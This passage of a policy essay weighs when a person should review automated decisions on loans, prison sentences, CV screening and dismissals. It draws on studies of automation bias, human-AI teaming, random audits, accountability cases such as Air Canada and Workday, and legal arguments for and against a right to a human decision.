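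With an error rate of 85%, the break-even ratio is 15 / 85, or about 0.18. A reviewer who reversed findings by tossing a coin would have reduced the number of mistakes, so the 44% is a poor result. Staff were involved in nearly 10,000 false findings of fraud, perhaps because they accepted the system's evidence or lacked the time to gather their own. The case strongly supports testing software before it can penalise anyone, more than it supports relying on staff to catch its mistakes.

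### Too much trust or too little

Reviewers can follow software when they shouldn't, which is called automation bias, or overrule it when it is right. One reason they overrule it is algorithm aversion, psychologists' term for people losing confidence in a forecasting algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it is still more accurate than they are. In some experiments, however, non-experts gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same advice from a person.

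Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. This shortfall appeared mainly in decision tasks, while people and AI did relatively well together at creating things such as text.

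The pairs did best when the person alone was better than the AI alone. In one experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%, so the people had overruled good advice more often than they corrected bad advice. People can often tell when the AI is wrong if they know the subject well, but not if they are close to guessing. These were mostly short laboratory tasks, and judges and underwriters work under very different conditions.

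In Green and Chen (2019), online participants predicted defendants' behavior more accurately when they saw a risk score, but less accurately than the score did alone. The scores also influenced them more strongly to raise their risk estimates for Black defendants than for white ones. A fair score could therefore lead to unfair decisions if reviewers accept high risk scores for one group more readily than for another.

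Better software can make reviewers less careful. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 CVs and gave some recruiters advice from AI systems of different quality. Recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the worse one. They spent less time on the CVs and more often accepted the AI's choice automatically. Recruiters with the worse AI learned to work with it, and this improvement came mainly from the more experienced ones.

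The result is a warning about relying on a person as a backup. It isn't a reason to buy bad software, since an employer could instead keep the good software and drop the reviewer. If the software is right 98% of the time, the reviewer has little reason to keep checking, and she will be out of practice when it makes a mistake. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Sele and Chugunova, which found that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate.

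Experts in a real workplace can be harder to sway. Lee and colleagues ran an experiment with admissions officers at a selective American university in 2021–22, covering 19,545 applications. The university had two models that were about equally accurate overall but put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each application, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the officer saw.

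Applicants were not noticeably more likely to be admitted when officers saw the more favourable score, even when the two models disagreed widely. The officers therefore protected applicants from an arbitrary difference between models. But they could have done this by giving the scores very little weight, so the experiment does not show that they could tell a good score from a bad one. The university also used no automatic cut-offs, so officers could set the score aside more easily than a recruiter can when software has already hidden the low-ranked applicants.

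The evidence that reviewers catch mistakes is better in child protection, where call workers in some American agencies decide whether to investigate a report of abuse or neglect. Lee and colleagues cite a study in which a fault made the software show some wrong risk scores. Workers were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule a score. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers' decisions also reduced the gap between Black and white children in how often reports led to an investigation. The gap was 9 percentage points, and would have been 20 if workers had followed the algorithm. These workers had heard or read the details of the report, which gave them evidence to question the score.

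Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that there is little evidence that judges rely too much on risk scores, and the trials and studies of overrides support them. This conclusion should not be extended to every reviewer. Judges must rule on each defendant and are used to making up their own minds, while a recruiter with one afternoon to read 2,000 applications has good reason to accept an automated ranking.

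### Designs that might do better

Reviewers who form their own opinion before they see the software's answer can't anchor on it. In an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), people chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Those who had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it followed wrong advice less often than those who saw the advice and an explanation straight away. They also disliked these arrangements most, so reviewers who are free to work around them at the office might do so.

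Independent opinions are also useful because they show which cases need more attention. Suppose software gets 10% of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions wrong and a reviewer gets 15% wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 220 cases, with the software right in 135 and the reviewer right in 85. A second reviewer can then study those 220 more closely, but has to be right in more than 61% of them (135 / 220) to improve on the software alone. This won't catch the 15 cases where the software and the first reviewer make the same mistake. In practice there would probably be more of these, because people and software often misjudge the same unusual cases.

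Showing how uncertain a prediction is might also help a reviewer decide when to trust it. Two loan applicants can have the same 12% predicted chance of default, even if one estimate is based on 15 years of repayments and the other on a single credit card. If the underwriter sees a range of 10% to 14% for the first and 4% to 30% for the second, she knows which applicant to ask for more documents. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested a simpler version, in which people predicted others' incomes with help from an AI that showed a confidence level for each prediction. People relied on the AI more when the confidence level was high and less when it was low, but their decisions did not become more accurate overall. They had no extra knowledge to use when the confidence level was low, whereas an underwriter may be able to get more information by asking for a payslip.

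The software could also defer a decision when it lacks evidence. *When AI Should Not Decide* (Alsayed, 2026) describes a system in which a language model assessed answers to interview questions. It could recommend advancing an applicant only if it found evidence of every required skill in her own words, and could recommend against her only if her answer showed bad practice. It deferred in all other cases. The fullest version also deferred if three differently worded versions of the same answer led to different results. Under these rules, an applicant who did not mention handling complaints would get a follow-up question instead of a rejection.

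Alsayed compared this with a simpler system that gave each answer a score from 1 to 4, rejected those at 1.5 or below, advanced those at 3 or above, and deferred the rest. That is an ordinary referral band. On 216 test answers, the published percentages correspond to these counts:

| System | Decided | Deferred | Decisions that disagreed with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with a referral band | 154 | 62 | 3 |
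| Evidence required | 200 | 16 | 9 |
| Evidence and consistent results required | 184 | 32 | 7 |

The referral band produced the fewest disagreements, but it deferred almost twice as many answers as the fullest version. The consistency check was not very selective. It held back 11 answers that the system would otherwise have decided, and ten of those decisions had agreed with the reference. The test also differed greatly from real hiring, because a language model wrote the answers, AI helped set the reference decisions, and no person handled the deferred cases. Alsayed, who works for the company Ducaltus, says the results don't show that the method makes better hiring decisions.

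Random audits can catch mistakes that are missed when people review only borderline scores. Suppose an employer's software rejects 9,500 applicants. A recruiter reads a random sample of 200 rejected applications, mixed with some successful ones, without seeing any of the scores. If the recruiter would have interviewed 20 of the 200, the employer can estimate that the software rejected about 950 people whom the recruiter would have interviewed, with a plausible range of 550 to 1,350. Reading the 200 rejected applications takes about ten hours, compared with 475 hours for all 9,500.

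The audit directly helps only 20 applicants, and it measures disagreement with a recruiter who may be wrong. To learn more, the employer could hire a few of the 20 and track their performance. The employer also has to act on the result, by changing the software or reading more applications. Gaube and colleagues include this kind of monitoring in their framework for oversight, but there seems to be no published trial comparing random audits with case-by-case review in lending, courts or hiring.

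Audits can at least catch a badly failing system early, with little work. Michigan's system ran for almost two years. If it was as inaccurate at the start as the later review found, properly investigating 200 randomly chosen automated fraud findings in the first few months would probably have shown about 170 to be wrong.

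## Which arguments for keeping a person in the decision hold up?

The arguments for keeping a person in the decision are strongest for sentencing people to prison and firing workers, and weakest for small loans. Some of them support other measures better. For example, the demand that someone take responsibility is a better reason to hold an employer accountable for its software than to have a recruiter skim the results.

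Much of the legal debate is about whether people have a right to a human decision. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, rejects a general right. He writes mainly about governments, and only about decisions that machines could plausibly make, meaning those that come in large numbers and leave enough past data to learn from. He includes welfare, hiring, and the predictions behind bail and sentencing, but excludes many of the questions that courts settle at trial.

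### Facts the data leave out

No file contains every relevant fact, and software usually works with what it receives. A human reviewer can notice that something is missing and ask about it, so they should be able to correct some of the software's mistakes. Huq cites the data scientist Cathy O'Neil's example of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only when one person took the trouble to look into it.

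A reviewer can consider facts the algorithm lacks, but can also consider irrelevant ones. For example, the bail judges who did badly when they overruled an algorithm more often jailed people for having an out-of-state address, which predicted little.

Huq's main example is American federal sentencing. Like a simple algorithm, the federal guidelines set a range of sentences based largely on the offence and the defendant's record. In 2005 the Supreme Court made them advisory. One study he cites found that differences between judges then doubled, so a defendant could get six more months if assigned a harsh judge. Some studies also found that racial gaps between similar defendants widened. Huq acknowledges that when judges differ, this doesn't prove either is wrong, because that depends on what punishment is for. Still, if judges had mainly been correcting the guidelines' mistakes, they would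 probably have agreed more often about which sentences to change.

He also argues that a reviewer adds little when the law has already fixed which facts count. A driver who breaks a 50 mph limit can't get off by showing that the road was empty. But reviewers can also check whether the recorded facts are true. Taylor needed that kind of review rather than an exception to a rule, because the background check was wrong.

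If the data omit something important, Huq would rather improve the data for everyone than rely on individuals to point it out. That makes sense for common facts, such as rent payments that don't appear in credit files. But it doesn't help a warehouse employee who packed fewer parcels because he was training two colleagues, which his supervisor already knows but no developer would think to collect data on.

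The argument therefore holds up when a reviewer can get a relevant fact that the software lacks. A supervisor who works with the employee she is judging often can, but a recruiter who rereads a CV that software has just scored usually can't.

### Someone has to answer for the outcome

When a decision wrongly harms someone, a person should have to explain it and put it right, because software can't be held to account in this way. That person doesn't have to be the one who examined the case, so the need for accountability doesn't by itself show that a person must make the decision.

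Adding a reviewer can put the blame on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares some operators of automated systems to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" is a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed, so the autopilot disconnected. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring highly automated Airbus planes. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice over and had begun replacing them, but it had not yet replaced the ones on this plane. The French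 investigators described a combination of causes, while American news coverage focused on the pilots.

Elish doesn't claim that the pilots did nothing wrong, or that operators always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had not delivered the dose. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first one, investigators had already blamed the manufacturer.

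She writes about how the press and public assign blame, which can differ from legal liability. An employer can similarly shift blame onto an employee without any publicity. Suppose it gives a recruiter four hours to confirm the software's ranking of 2,000 applicants, or about seven seconds each. If a rejected applicant complains, the employer can say that a recruiter made the decision.

Courts can hold the institution responsible instead. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a reduced fare after booking. In 2024 the airline told a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but the tribunal held the airline responsible. *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants* (Montgomery, 2026) compares this with Workday's defence in *Mobley v. Workday*. Air Canada blamed its chatbot and Workday points to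 the employers who use its software, but both defences shift responsibility away from the company. In June 2026 a federal judge ruled that Workday must also answer claims under California civil rights law and federal disability law. She has not decided whether its software discriminated.

An institution can reverse a wrong decision, compensate the person and change the software for everyone else, whereas a reviewer such as a recruiter may only be able to reverse the decision. But in a large company where dozens of people chose, built and configured the system, it can be unclear who is responsible. The company could prevent this by naming a senior manager who controls the system's cut-off and budget and can switch it off. That manager would be responsible for every decision without having to read every file.

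### A hearing from someone who can understand

A defendant facing prison may want to explain that he acted out of fear, or that he is sorry. According to the argument from respect, a court owes him a hearing before it punishes him, and a real hearing requires someone who can understand what he says and change the outcome because of it. If software can't understand fear or regret, a person has to decide.

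Huq doubts that human decisions are always more respectful than automated ones. A welfare applicant may have to describe her problems to a hurried stranger who takes a dislike to her, and an impersonal system might spare her that humiliation. He also distrusts the word "dignity", which US Supreme Court justices have used in five senses, according to a 2011 survey. He suggests that the wish for a human decision may be a habit that the next generation won't share. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, a commentary on his article, also suggests that public preferences may change.

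Hearings may also have practical benefits. The psychologist Tom Tyler and others have argued that people are more willing to obey officials who they feel treated them fairly. Huq notes that other researchers have recently challenged the evidence, and even if Tyler's claim is right, an institution could provide hearings only because they make people easier to govern.

In a passage that Huq quotes, the legal philosopher T.R.S. Allan argues that people exercise their moral responsibility as equal citizens when they take part in a legal process, and that the law's claim to their allegiance depends on their taking part. On this view, a court that sentenced a man without hearing him would wrong him even if it chose the right sentence. Huq is not convinced, but admits in a footnote that he may not have a complete answer. Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that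 decisions about people involve special moral and emotional considerations that the usual case for automation leaves out.

The argument for keeping a person in the decision seems much stronger for a prison sentence than for a credit card limit, and Huq's distinction between predicting and blaming helps explain why. Suppose a laptop's screen saver is blue 90% of the time. Its owner can reasonably guess from another room that the screen is blue. A friend who sees the blue screen has a different kind of evidence, because he would have believed something else if it had been another colour.

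Blaming someone requires evidence about what that person did. If 90 of the 100 people at a concert got in without paying, and nobody knows which 90, a court that fined all 100 would be right 90% of the time, but the ten who had paid would have gained nothing by obeying the law. A lender setting a card limit is making a prediction and doesn't have to establish a past act, so it can use statistics about similar customers.

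The lender also isn't accusing the customer of anything. If it sets the limit too low, she can ask again later or try another lender. A criminal sentence publicly condemns someone for what he did, and he can't easily undo that. Even Huq thinks machines are unsuited to decisions with an ethical element, including many that courts make at trial. His position allows software to predict whether the man will reoffend, but that prediction doesn't determine how much punishment he deserves.

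Some dismissals are also accusations. An employee accused of stealing should be able to answer the charge before a person who can believe her. Workers dismissed because their warehouse is closing may still want a meeting, but they have not been accused of anything.

Having a human reviewer isn't enough to satisfy this argument. A recruiter who spends seven seconds on a CV doesn't give the applicant a hearing, and neither does a manager who meets an employee after irreversibly deciding to dismiss her.

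### Is review on request enough?

Every system makes mistakes, and the person affected by a decision has the most reason to look for them. That person needs a way to challenge the decision and someone who can reverse it. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, propose an individual right of this kind, modelled on due process, to work alongside rules for testing whole systems. The right would not by itself require a person to review each case in advance, so a lender could let software decide and have staff review only the refusals that applicants challenge.

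How much a right to human review helps depends on how many people use it. Suppose a lender's software refuses 10,000 applicants, 1,000 of them wrongly. If 50 of the 1,000 ask for a review and the reviewer reverses 30 of those refusals, the lender has corrected 3% of its wrongful refusals. Reversing all 50 would raise that only to 5%.

No one seems to have published figures on how often loan or job applicants ask for human review of an automated decision, or how often reviewers reverse one. A reversal rate would be hard to interpret without knowing who had asked. A high rate might mean the software makes many mistakes, or that only people with very clear cases bother to ask.

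Huq expects wealth, knowledge and social class to influence who appeals. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 wrongly refused applicants in the example are well off, and 40 of them ask for a review, compared with ten of the other 500. If the reviewer reverses 60% of the refusals reviewed in each group, 24 well-off applicants and six of the others get their loans. Levesque (2024) uses the term "analog privilege" for elites' access to treatment by humans where automation is the general rule.

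Some people whom the software correctly refused will also appeal, and a reviewer may believe them. Huq points out that these mistakes do harm too. If a welfare office reverses a correct refusal, for example, the money may not reach someone who needs it more.

A lender could reduce these problems by showing each applicant the main facts it used and letting her dispute any of them with a single click. It should also use each successful challenge to find other applicants affected by the same error. If one challenge reveals that the software misses second salaries on bank statements, the lender can recheck everyone it has refused since the fault began, which could help hundreds of people who never complained.

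The right to appeal an automated decision afterwards may be enough for a small loan, which the lender can still make a week later, but it is not enough for prison or dismissal. A successful appeal can't give someone back the months he spent in jail, and a dismissed employee may miss her rent before anyone reads her complaint.

Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, is more pessimistic about the European right in Article 22 of the GDPR. He concludes that it has failed to serve any of the purposes usually given for it, from accurate decisions to personal dignity. He favours looking for other legal ways to strengthen human agency, which could supplement or replace having a person in the loop.

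### One fault that reaches everyone

A fault in widely used hiring software can affect every applicant it screens. Ten recruiters will make different mistakes, so if one wrongly rejects a good applicant, another may still accept her. Research on shared hiring algorithms suggests that she can lose that second chance when the same software replaces all ten. Mobley's rejections for more than 100 jobs would be an extreme example if he can prove that a fault in Workday's software was responsible.

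The argument assumes that people's mistakes are independent, but prejudice can be as widespread as any software. In an earlier example, three recruiters each wrongly rejected 30% of good applicants. If their mistakes were unrelated, only 2.7% of good applicants would fail with all three. Now suppose the recruiters share a prejudice that makes them all reject the same 15% of good applicants. They make their other mistakes independently, and each still rejects 30% in total. The share who fail with all three becomes

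0.15 + 0.85 × (0.15 / 0.85)³ = 0.155, or 15.5%

That is much closer to the 20% who would fail with the shared software in the same example. The recruiters' prejudice would also be harder to remove, because employers would have to change the habits of hundreds of recruiters who may not be aware of them, while a software company can correct one model for all its customers.

Recruiters who all see the same software's scores may also judge applicants more alike. Employers that want to limit shared mistakes could use different screening methods from one another, or interview a few randomly chosen applicants who scored below the cut-off. The risk of shared mistakes is therefore a good reason to vary selection methods, but keeping people in the decision is only one way to do that.

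### The case for removing people

Software can treat identical cases identically, work quickly and cost less per decision. It is also easier to test. An auditor can run 10,000 applications through a scoring model twice, changing only the names, and compare the results. She can't test a judge this way, because the judge would remember the first round. Huq distinguishes testing a system's code from testing how it behaves in use, and thinks time spent on either may often do more good than reviewing individual cases.

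Automated systems differ in how consistent they are and how easily they can be audited. Outsiders can't fully audit COMPAS because its formula is secret, and a language model may give the same CV different marks on different days. A consistent system can also repeat the same mistake in many cases.

A plan in Nevada shows how speed can conflict with review. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes software meant to cut the time for an unemployment-benefit ruling from three hours to five minutes. The software would use the hearing transcript and documents to recommend approving, denying or modifying the claim, and a human referee would then sign or revise the decision. Faster rulings would help people waiting for benefits, but a referee can't read a long transcript in five minutes. Disagreeing with the software would also take more work than signing, because the referee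 would have to revise the decision and the state would investigate the discrepancy. If the software is accurate enough for a five-minute check, the referee may add little, and if it isn't, five minutes is probably too short to find its mistakes.

Insisting that people make the decisions can also lead to worse results. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using a machine learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. The people who replaced it had a much lower success rate.

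Huq tentatively suggests replacing the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". Besides giving accurate probabilities, the system should not rely on flawed training data and should meet the usual standards of its industry. Solove and Matsumi object to arguments that justify automation by pointing to how badly people decide, because human failings don't show that a machine will do better. The fair comparison is between the particular software an institution plans to buy and the people who would otherwise do the work.

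### When oversight rules protect bad systems

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 such policies. They let governments use algorithms on the assumption that people will catch the mistakes. But the evidence suggests that people can't do this reliably, so the policies make flawed systems look safe enough to use. When something goes wrong, front-line staff can take the blame for a system their superiors chose.

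The *Loomis* ruling in Wisconsin fits this description, because the court relied partly on judges' discretion when it allowed a secret formula into sentencing.

Green's alternative would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm for a decision before adopting it, and to show evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public would then have to review and approve that justification through a democratic process. Nevada, for example, could give referees 100 recommendations with known mistakes, allow five minutes for each, and count how many mistakes they catch. If they missed most of them, the state could no longer offer their signatures as a safeguard.

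His criticism is convincing where a rule relies on untested reviewers. It is weaker where reviewers have their own evidence, as the child protection workers did when they rejected faulty risk scores. Advance approval also can't catch every later mistake. A system may become less accurate as conditions change, and even a good one will wrong some people, who need a way to challenge its decisions.

The proposal covers only governments, and no public body votes on a bank's credit model. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Katyal (2019) suggests codes of conduct, impact statements and whistleblower protection to hold private companies to account. A company that writes its own impact statement has an obvious reason to judge itself favorably, so protecting employees who know otherwise is especially useful.

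### Four decisions compared

The table judges how strongly each argument supports having a person examine the case before the decision takes effect.

| Argument | Small loan | Prison sentence | CV rejection | Dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting mistakes | Weak, unless the reviewer gets new evidence | Moderate; a hearing brings out new facts, some of them irrelevant | Weak; the recruiter usually has only the same CV | Strong; managers often know what the data omit |
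| Responsibility | Weak; the lender can answer | Strong; the judge must justify the punishment | Weak; the employer can answer | Moderate; the employer can answer, but the manager should give reasons |
| Respect | Weak | Strong | Weak at the first stage | Strong if the employer alleges misconduct |
| Chance to challenge | Weak; later review can usually repair the harm | Strong | Moderate; the job may be gone by the time of the review | Strong |
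| Limiting widespread error | Moderate if many lenders use one score | Moderate, but judges can share prejudices | Moderate if many employers use one screen | Weak, unless many employers use one system |
| Case for removing people | Strong | Weak | Strong for popular jobs | Weak; there are few cases and mistakes are costly |

A lender can reasonably let software decide on small loans if it tests the software, gives reasons for decisions and makes refusals easy to challenge. The lender can still have an underwriter review applications where another document might change the decision.

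A prison sentence needs a judge, even if a formula predicts reoffending better than she does. She can use the prediction when she considers public safety, but she also has to decide how much the defendant is to blame and explain that to him. Judges' discretion can still do harm, and the growth in sentencing differences between federal judges after 2005 is a good reason to keep guidelines, publish each judge's record and let defendants appeal.

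Dismissal is closer to sentencing than to lending because the employee may have an explanation that no performance score contains, and losing her income can do serious harm before a later review reverses the decision. An employer also dismisses far fewer employees than it rejects job applicants, so it can usually hear from each employee before it decides.

CV rejection is the hardest of the four. One rejection may matter little to an applicant, but she could be out of work for months if similar screens keep rejecting her. An employer with 2,000 applicants for ten jobs can't give each of them a hearing, and having a recruiter glance at each CV for seven seconds would mostly give people someone to blame. The employer would do better to show that the screen picks good workers before using it, and then have recruiters check a random sample of the rejections. If they keep finding good candidates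 in the sample, the employer should also reconsider the other rejected applicants.
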